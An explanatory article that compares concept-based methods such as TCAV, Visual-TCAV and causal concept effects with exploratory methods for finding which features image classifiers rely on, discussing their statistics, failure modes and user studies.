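# Concept-based versus exploratory methods for explaining image classifiers

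## Two ways to find out what an image classifier relies on

An image classifier takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" and "wolf". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples without anyone specifying which visual properties to use. A classifier can therefore come to depend on a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) worked with a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass, and made little use of the animal itself.

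An investigator can look for such a dependence in two ways. The first requires a suspicion to start from. An investigator who suspects snow, for example, can collect pictures of it and measure whether it changes the classifier's score. The second, which requires no prior suspicion, is to survey the features the classifier responds to and look for any that should not be there. These features come without names, so somebody then has to work out what they are and whether the classifier really uses them.

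### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a photograph of a wolf standing in snow as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and the list it computes for a given image is called its activation. In *Concept-based explanations*, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) teach their students the "conventional wisdom" that the first layer detects edges, the next layers find parts such as ears, the highest layers detect whole objects, and the last layer classifies the image. This description simplifies real networks but is good enough to reason with.

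The raw score for a class is called its logit. If the wolf logit is 4 and the husky logit is 2, the usual conversion into probabilities gives "wolf" about 88%.

A gradient measures how fast a logit changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. For the logit $z_k$ of class $k$ and the pixel at position $(a,b)$ of an image $x$, it is $\partial z_k / \partial x_{a,b}$. A positive value means that a small increase in that pixel raises the score for the class. Gradients can also be taken with respect to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write a classifier as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns the image into the activations of a chosen layer and $g$ turns those activations into scores. An investigator can then measure how the wolf logit responds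 to a change in the activations. This is useful because a pattern in the activations might represent "snow", which no single pixel can do.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The most widespread visual explanation of a classifier's decision is a heatmap, a copy of the image in which brightness or colour marks how much each pixel mattered. Many heatmap methods start from the pixel gradients just described. If the bright area lies on the snow behind the wolf, the map is enough to show that the classifier relies on the snow. If it lies on the ears, the viewer still does not know whether their colour, texture, size or shape made the difference. Colin and colleagues describe this problem as "where" without "what", because knowing that a classifier uses the ear does not tell anyone whether it responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. Size and colour are especially hard to show on a heatmap because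 they have no location of their own, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out, and a map of where to change an image does not show how to change it. People guess the rest, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that their guesses can differ from what the model does.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by having 1,150 online participants learn to predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. Participants studied fifteen images in three sessions of five, either with heatmaps from one of six methods or without heatmaps. After each session, they predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without heatmaps. On the husky and wolf task, participants who had trained without heatmaps were right 62.9% of the time after the last session, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. Some heatmaps also helped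 participants learn how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves. None of the six methods helped on a third task, in which the classifier often confused kit foxes and red foxes.

They think the highlighted regions of the two foxes look too much alike for location to be informative. Across the three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions were more similar. With so few tasks, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it also fits the husky result, where the location revealed the answer. More accurate heatmaps may not solve the problem, because a standard measure of faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the classifier computes, did not predict which heatmaps people found useful.

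Heatmaps can also fail to show people which part of a picture mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, then tested them on pictures without words to learn whether they depended on the object or the caption. Fifty people looked at two kinds of heatmap and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered to the network. They correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The caption had its own place in the picture, so missing information about colour or shape cannot fully explain the failure.

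One possible cause is visual salience. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heatmap methods may favour structures that stand out, whether or not these carry information about the class. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue on a scan, so a heatmap may look right when it has highlighted a lesion only because the lesion is conspicuous. Heatmaps may also mislead viewers about which features matter. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that participants noticed highlighted features and suggested that these mattered to the outcome. It cautions that they may give too little weight to important features outside the highlights. Each heatmap also covers only one image, so someone has to examine many of them to draw a conclusion about wolves in general.

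### Naming before the search or after it

It is most useful to group methods for identifying what an image classifier relies on by when they name a feature. Named-concept methods start with a named concept and then test whether the classifier relies on it. The user may define the concept with example images, as in TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues, which measures how consistently a concept such as stripes raises the score for a class such as zebra. Other methods use a dataset in which people have labelled the concepts, or a list of words that a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) can match to images. None of these methods can identify a concept that nobody supplied.

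Exploratory methods leave naming until last. Some run an algorithm over the activations to extract concepts, which are directions or groups found without concept labels. Others use a generative model to edit images, and people look at the edits to see what changed. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that people still have to label extracted concepts by hand. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) automates part of this labelling by extracting features first and then picking a name for each from a large vocabulary. The method is still exploratory because the vocabulary doesn't affect which features it extracts. Someone can correct a bad name later by looking at the images.

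The two approaches share a history. Kim and colleagues ended their paper with directions for future work, including ways to identify concepts automatically. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, an early extraction method that does roughly this and then scores the concepts it finds with TCAV.

Captioning falls between concept-based and exploratory methods. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) uses a captioning model to describe the images a classifier gets wrong, then collects the words that recur. The user doesn't have to write a list of concepts, which is an improvement over earlier methods that matched errors to a fixed vocabulary. But the method can find a feature only if the captioning model has a word for it and uses that word.

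Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, who audit vision-language models with a related technique, give this limit a name, the "caption vocabulary", and their mathematics shows how hard a limit it is. They compare how often captions mention a thing among a model's top-ranked images with how often they mention it in the whole dataset. Suppose the captioner mentions the thing in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and in a share $\beta$ of those that do not. Then, on average,

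$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

Parent and colleagues conclude from this that a biased captioner still gets the direction of an association right as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But the same equation implies that if the captioner never mentions a property, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however strong the true association may be. A faint scanner artefact would probably be missed for this reason.

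In the literature, the label "concept-based" covers both sides of this division. Kůr and colleagues use it both for methods in which the user specifies the concepts and for methods that discover them without labels. Lee and colleagues and Poeta and colleagues do the same, and call the two groups "supervised" and "unsupervised". *FACE* (2025) describes three label-free extraction methods, ACE, ICE and CRAFT, as concept-based. Poeta and colleagues also identify four different things that are called "concepts", from attributes that people define to clusters of similar samples.

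Here, a concept is a visual property that a person can recognise. A named-concept method tests or reports only concepts specified beforehand, and "concept-based" has this narrow sense when contrasted with "exploratory". ACE and related methods therefore count as exploratory. They return extracted concepts, which may turn out on inspection not to be recognisable concepts.

### Control, breadth and null results

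A method gives the user control if the user can choose a concept before running it and get a number for that concept and a given class, with some way of telling the number from chance. TCAV meets this standard, but extraction alone does not, because a user who wants to know about snow gets an answer only if snow is among the extracted concepts.

Breadth is the range of features a method can reveal without anyone having listed them. To test it directly, one can build a classifier with a known fault and see whether the method reveals the fault to a user who hasn't been told about it. Before running such an experiment, one can also consider what a feature needs for the method to reveal it. Depending on the method, this may be a place on the user's list, a word in the captioner's vocabulary, a separable pattern in the activations, or a visible form that a generative model can draw.

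An unlisted concept can be a familiar one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish concepts that go into a method from concepts that come out of it, and they call a concept unknown when the practitioner cannot specify beforehand that it answers the question. For example, everyone knows what snow is, but a practitioner may not know beforehand that the wolf classifier depends on it.

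Their review also gives a reason to assess control and breadth separately, because a method can do poorly on one and well on the other. The review discusses language models and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Across 113 tasks of detecting a specified concept in text, detectors that used sparse-autoencoder features did no better than those that used the original activations. But sparse autoencoders did well at proposing concepts nobody had specified, such as those that predict which headlines people click. Peng and colleagues acknowledge more encouraging recent results on known concepts, and the evidence from text supports only a hypothesis about image classifiers.

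Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a similar trade-off in models built around concepts from the start. Full labelling gives precise control, while no labelling allows automatic discovery, which they regard as low in trust by definition. That judgement seems too hasty for an existing classifier, because an investigator can test a feature after discovering it.

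Control and breadth also determine what it means when a method finds nothing. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the class logit rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept, and its null value is 0.5. If repeated runs cannot distinguish the score for snow from 0.5, this set of snow pictures produced no consistent push in one direction at this layer. The classifier may still rely on snow, because the score reflects only the direction of each change. If snow raised the wolf logit in half the wolf pictures and lowered it in the other half, the score would also be 0.5. Poeta and colleagues also report settings in which TCAV gives low scores while a test that allows non-linear boundaries between concept and non-concept gives high ones. Testing for snow also provides no information about whether the classifier relies on other concepts, such as dog collars.

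With an exploratory method, a null result means that a feature is missing from the output, which has more possible causes. The classifier may ignore snow. The algorithm may have merged snow with something else or returned too few features, and Poeta and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the concepts ACE extracts are sufficient to explain a prediction. A generative model may fail to draw the feature; *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a generator trained on retinal images that does not necessarily render the signs of a particular disease. Or the output may show the feature, but the person reading it may not recognise it. If the snow pictures are well chosen, a null result from TCAV is therefore better evidence about snow than its absence from an exploratory method's output, but only the exploratory method could have found the collars.

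## Testing a named concept with TCAV

An investigator who suspects that a wolf classifier relies on snow can test this with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The classifier does not need to be retrained, and its training data does not need labels for snow. TCAV does require access to the classifier's activations and gradients, so it cannot be used on systems that return only an answer.

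### From example images to a score

The investigator starts with a concept set, the example images that define the concept (here, photographs of snow), and a set of random images for comparison. The investigator then runs both sets through the classifier up to one chosen layer and records the activations.

The next step is to train a linear classifier to separate the snow activations from the random ones. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This defines a flat boundary through the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the snow side. If the linear classifier does badly on new pictures of snow, the test should stop because there is no usable direction. If it does well, the layer's activations contain information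 about snow, but the later layers may not use it.

To find out whether they do, the investigator takes a set of wolf images and computes how fast the wolf logit rises in each as the activations move in the direction of the CAV. If $h$ turns an image $x$ into activations, $g_k$ turns the activations into the logit for class $k$, and $v$ is the CAV, this sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

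The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is above zero.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and there are four wolf images.

| Image | Gradient of the wolf logit | $S$ | Above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | yes |
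| 3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. If the third gradient were $(20, -40)$, $S$ for that image would be −20 and the average over the four images would fall from about 0.4 to about −4.5, but the score would still be 0.75. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so two concepts can both score 1.0 for a class even if one moves the logit a hundred times as much as the other.

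### Telling the score from chance

A concept set of random images also produces a CAV, and this meaningless vector can give a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, the test rejected CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebra.

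A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would pass easily. A badly chosen concept set can also pass, because the repeated runs vary only the random images.

Some concepts overlap so much that testing each against random images is uninformative. For example, dots, stripes and mesh are all textures, and their CAVs may point in similar directions. A relative CAV uses images of the other concepts instead of random images, so the vector for stripes points away from dots and mesh.

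Relative CAVs make finer distinctions, but their scores measure a concept only relative to others. With two concepts, swapping their roles reverses the vector and the sign of every $S$, so the score of 0.75 for one concept in the example above would become 0.25 for the other. One of them will usually score higher, even if the classifier makes little use of either.

### What the first experiments found

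Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3, a later Google network, mostly with relative CAVs. Many results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". One racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", a link that an earlier study had found but not measured.

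For the class "dumbbell", the researchers used a search engine to collect just 30 pictures per concept. In their test, arms were more important than the other concepts they tried. This matched earlier work, in which images generated to show what a network associated with dumbbells also contained an arm.

These results are plausible, but nobody knew for certain what the two networks relied on. The captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers allowed a stricter test. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures whose captions were wrong at different rates, from never to always, and compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the object were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

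People who judged the same question from heatmaps did little better than guessing. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more in one network and saw no difference in another, but the object mattered more in both. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can show which of two known concepts matters more to a network. It doesn't show whether TCAV can find faults that nobody suspects, because the researchers planted the captions themselves.

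The last experiment used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from level 0 to 4. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. This may explain why the model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor advising the project said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1, but the researchers did not test whether doing so would correct the grades.

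### Noise that more images do not remove

Each batch of random images gives a slightly different CAV, but the CAV varies less when the batches are larger. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and their experiments agreed. However, in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as $N$ grew.

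They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose a fifth wolf image has the gradient $(0.4, -0.3)$. With the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, its sensitivity is exactly zero. If the next batch of random images gives the CAV $(0.61, 0.79)$, the sensitivity is 0.007 and the image counts fully in favour of snow. With $(0.59, 0.81)$, it is −0.007 and the image doesn't count at all. Using more random images makes these differences smaller, but the image still counts either fully or not at all. A class with many images near zero sensitivity will therefore have an unstable score however well the investigator estimates the CAV.

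Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images into several batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores. The variance then falls in proportion to the number of batches. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this use of the images. Smaller batches make each CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5 and can make a real effect look weaker than it is. They prefer to train one CAV on all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one,

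$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $S(x)$ that comes from noise in the CAV, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With $\tau = 0.4$ for all four images in the table, they would count as 0.99, 0.89, 0.31 and 0.84 instead of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The score would be 0.76, almost the same as before, but a small change in the CAV could no longer move it by a quarter.

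Schnoor and colleagues also derive a flatter version of the curve, which has the same average as the batch method and no more variance under their assumptions. This helps reconcile the two recommendations, since averaging over batches is better than counting signs with a single CAV, and a gradual count with a single CAV may be better still. They tested this on photographs of ten kinds of bird, with ten attributes and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied the most and the flatter version the least, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the choice of method matters most for borderline concepts.

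The gradual count doesn't remove all the noise. For an image with a true sensitivity of zero, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, no matter how many images were used to train the CAV. Its variance is then 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no count. The gradual count also doesn't measure how much a concept matters. As the number of images grows, $\tau$ shrinks, and even a weak but real effect eventually counts as nearly 1.

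### Whether the vector points at the concept

A stable CAV can still point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traces one cause to the linear classifier, which is trained only to separate two sets of images, so its weights can depend on features unrelated to the concept.

In an invented example, snow raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is $(1, 0)$. Something unrelated, such as overall brightness, makes both activations vary together, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear classifier for snow subtracts most of the second activation from the first to cancel this shared variation, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. For a wolf image with the gradient $(0.5, 1)$, the true direction gives a sensitivity of 0.5, while the classifier's weights give $0.5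 - 0.9 = -0.4$. The sign is wrong even though the classifier separates the images as well as any linear classifier could.

Pahde and colleagues propose a simpler vector, the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the other images. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$. To test it on real networks, they added or removed a concept in otherwise identical images and recorded how the activations changed. On three datasets, their vector was closer to this change than the usual CAV was in every convolutional layer of the network they examined.

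They also built a dataset of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class. A network could classify these birds only by using that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In two of three networks, the difference of averages gave the most extreme score possible for every class, while the usual CAVs did not. In the third network, all the CAVs did equally well. The difference of averages is also about 46 times as fast as logistic regression, according to a measurement that Wenkmann and Garreau cite.

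Subtracting averages does not help if the concept images share something besides the concept. Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, instead of pooling all the species, and found that attribute scores could change considerably. The direction found by pooling may have partly represented species.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of mixture deliberately. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles of any colour, using images of small coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. Stripes and triangles correctly received high TCAV scores, but so did red. The CAVs for red and triangle had become similar because the two concepts were correlated in the training data.

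Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably did not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This makes a large effect of red unlikely, but red could still have raised the logit a little without causing errors. Recolouring the triangles would have been a more direct test.

The result can also depend on the layer tested, which an investigator who tests only one layer would not notice. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. Yet stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and no clear influence in earlier ones. Of the combinations of concept and class they tried in this network, only 2.1% showed complete disagreement between layers about the direction of an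 effect, but 14% showed substantial disagreement.

TCAV scores can look convincing even when they are not meaningful. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. The scores were high for the signs of malignancy and mostly agreed across layers, which would normally be reassuring. But linear classifiers trained to separate images with a sign from random images were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Training against images without the sign raised this to between 60% and 75%, but then CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often the most similar to each other. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful. They also tested for rulers, which doctors sometimes place beside a lesion and which would be a spurious signal. The linear classifiers recognised rulers well,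 but the score was above its chance level in one layer and below it in another, so it remained unclear whether the melanoma classifier relied on rulers.

### Measuring how much a concept contributes

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives results for single images and shows where in the image the network has recognised the concept, neither of which the original TCAV does. It also replaces TCAV's count of signs with an estimate of the concept's contribution.

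Visual-TCAV applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Visual-TCAV computes the CAV as a difference of averages, then averages it over positions to get one weight per map. The weighted sum of an image's feature maps is a concept map, which is bright where the network detects something like the concept. If the map for "snow" is bright on the wolf's white fur, the investigator can see that the CAV captures something other than snow.

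The contribution comes from integrated gradients, a method that follows the logit as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. It adds up the gradients along the way and gives each activation a share of the total change in the logit. This avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients, which can be close to zero when a feature has already had its full effect. Visual-TCAV then rescales the shares and computes

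$$\text{contribution} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \sum_k p_k\, A_{k,ij},$$

where $A_{k,ij}$ is the share that belongs to feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $p_k$ is the concept's weight for that map, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the concept map at that position. In a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

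To compare the two methods, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They put a coloured tag with a letter on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, using a different tag for each class. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong tags. Networks that relied more on the tags made more mistakes.

The TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in the first four networks, even though the objects' importance differed greatly. All four networks could recognise the objects, with accuracies above 95% on untagged images, so the logits still responded to them. The contributions calculated by Visual-TCAV followed the changes in accuracy much more closely. TCAV correctly identified which concepts the networks responded to, but it could not show that the networks were relying more on the tags and less on the objects.

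The same experiment exposed a limit of Visual-TCAV. The network trained only on tagged images labelled every image as a zebra unless it contained the cucumber or taxi tag. The zebra tag did not affect its predictions, and Visual-TCAV correctly gave that tag a contribution of almost zero. But with more than two classes the method keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show that a tag lowers the score for a class, and this network identified zebras by the absence of the other two tags. The calculation is practical, taking between 5 and 30 minutes for 200 images and seven layers on a desktop computer with a single graphics card. De Santis and colleagues regard collecting the example images as the main burden.

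### Sensitivity and causal effect

Investigators usually want to know whether the classifier's output would change if the snow were not there, and none of these scores measures that directly. The sensitivity $S$ describes the effect of a tiny step from the current activations. If the wolf logit rises with the first patches of snow and then levels off, $S$ will be close to zero in a picture of deep snow, even though removing all the snow would greatly lower the logit.

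*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shifts the activations along the CAV instead of using the gradient, and measures how the prediction changes. This can capture larger effects, but it still depends on the CAV representing the concept, and the shifted activations may not correspond to any possible image.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose a measure that does without a CAV. Their causal concept effect is the average difference in the classifier's output $f(I)$ between images $I$ with the concept and images without it, when everything else stays the same:

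$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

The expression $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image. This differs from selecting images that already contain the concept, because those images may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, photographs with snow may also contain more wolves.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that classifies bars as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its answers stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the bars. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. They suggest that the score was misleading because colour and class were correlated. This would fit a later finding by Nicolson and colleagues that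 the CAVs for red and triangle were similar.

In a more realistic test, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, more often in one class than in the other. They could measure the object's true effect on the output for "bathroom" by comparing the same photographs with and without it. They also estimated the effect with a generative model, which would be necessary for a concept that is hard to paste in.

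| Bathrooms with object | Showers with object | True effect | Estimate from generative model | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the object's importance. The numbers are not directly comparable, since "no effect" is 0 on one scale and 0.5 on the other, and TCAV did rank the four networks correctly. But the true effect more than doubled between the second row and the last, while the TCAV score rose only from 0.94 to 1.00. A high score is a poor guide to the size of an effect, and the coloured bars show that it can occur even when there is no effect.

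The causal measure is also difficult to apply, because it requires changing the concept and nothing else. A generative model trained on biased data may learn the same correlations as the classifier and add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. The estimates also depend on how the generative model is used. Those in the table come from pairs of entirely generated images. When Goyal and colleagues instead compared real photographs with generated versions, the estimate for the last row was only 0.35, about half the true effect.

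They suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect on the output, and that changing a meaningless random label has almost none. A generative model's estimates are probably wrong if it fails either check, and may be wrong even if it passes both.

For a concept such as a hospital tag, an investigator can avoid the generative model by pasting the tag into some images and covering it up in others. Removing snow from a photograph is harder because it also requires changing the light and inventing the ground underneath.

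## Choosing the concepts and their example images

A named-concept method covers only the concepts on the investigator's list, so what it can show depends largely on the choice of concepts and example images. For example, an investigator who collects snow pictures taken on overcast days may end up testing for grey light instead of snow.

### The same classifier explained twice

Labelling images with concepts is slow, so many researchers use an existing labelled dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts.

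Their simplest method used a regression to predict the classifier's answer from the concepts labelled in each image. The concepts with the largest weights served as the explanation. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Dog was a top concept for "corn field" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

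They also used NetDissect, a method that names single neurons after the labelled objects that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names with ADE20k than with Pascal. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Neurons that respond to several things could explain this, but in the paper's supplement, which counts 69 mismatches instead of 60, only 7 of the mismatched neurons responded strongly to both of the objects they were named after.

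For TCAV, they trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 concepts. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Pahde and colleagues showed that the weights of linear classifiers also depend on unrelated variation in the images, which may explain some of this difference. The comparison covers only the vectors, not the TCAV scores, but there is little reason to expect two nearly perpendicular vectors to give the same scores.

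In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues measure how badly a dataset fits a classifier by retraining only the classifier's last layer, using images from the new dataset and the classifier's own answers as labels. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the original answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier on images from its own dataset. An explanation limited to the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better, because the retrained layer had access to everything the network computes. The researchers therefore advise using images that resemble the training data, though they admit that few labelled datasets exist.

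### Concepts that are harder than the class

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers suggests that the classifier recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. This is less plausible if showers are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well models recognise concepts and scene classes using average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain something above images that do not, adjusted for how common that thing is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for toilet to 9.6% for screen door.

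The gap probably overstates the problem, because a concept needed only slightly more than ten example images to qualify, and some concepts may have scored badly because they had too few examples. But a classifier that cannot reliably detect screen doors is unlikely to depend on them, and a high weight for "screen door" may only mean that screen doors and bathrooms appear in the same photographs.

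### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also had 125 online participants use concept explanations. Each participant ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and a program added up the concepts' weights to give a score for each of four classes. The participant then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

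| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would always lead to the right class, so participants could have scored 100%. Participants mostly failed because they misjudged which concepts were present, and the concepts gave them little advantage over plain examples.

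The paper recommends using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of participants' preferences: 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Guessing accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The limit applies to explanations that people must take in all at once, so an investigator can still test a hundred concepts one at a time with TCAV, provided the statistical test accounts for the number of attempts.

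### What the contrast images do

A CAV depends on the images without the concept as much as on those with it. A review of Kim and colleagues' method, published on the appliedAI TransferLab website, warns that a CAV for "male" may instead represent "human with suit" if the user chooses the counterexamples carelessly.

Suppose 40 of 50 pictures of men show suits, and 1 of 50 random pictures does. A linear classifier that detects suits and ignores sex would be right 89 times out of 100. If the contrast set instead contains 50 women, 40 of them in suits, the same rule would be right 50 times out of 100, and the classifier would need to use a different feature to separate the two sets.

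High accuracy therefore does not prove that a CAV represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* (2025) with CAVs for 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained an ordinary linear classifier and collected images without horses that it mistook for horse images. They then trained a second classifier with only these horseless images as its examples of "horse". On new images, the second classifiers recognised their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". The ordinary CAVs had evidently learned much of the same context, such as the fields where horses stand.

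The position of a concept in the pictures can also change the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues showed that pictures with stripes only on the left can produce a CAV for "stripes on the left". Such a CAV is useful for checking whether a classifier treats both sides of an image alike, but misleading if the investigator wanted to test stripes in general.

### Generated concept sets

Text-to-image models can produce example images for almost any concept that has a name. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these images can replace photographs. The researchers collected 3,860 real images of 41 concepts and had three image generators make 200 images of each concept. They paired every concept with a related class, such as "dotted" with "dalmatian", and tested four classifiers.

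They first compared the CAVs from real and generated images. The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator, but it varied widely between concepts. It was above 0.7 for "honeycombed" and at most 0.31 for "cast iron".

Next, they split each concept set into random halves of various sizes and compared the resulting CAVs. Those from generated images agreed with each other more closely at every size. The researchers attribute this closer agreement to a lack of variety in the images. A narrow concept set can therefore give very consistent CAVs that miss much of the concept.

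The third analysis used Visual-TCAV to calculate how much each concept contributed to its class. Replacing real concept images with generated ones changed the contribution by about 0.04 on average. In the fourth analysis, an image editor removed the concept from the class images. The contribution fell by an average of 0.031 with real concept sets and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. On average, swapping the concept set therefore changed the contribution more than removing the concept did. The editing seems to have worked, because larger falls in contribution went with larger falls in the probability of the class.

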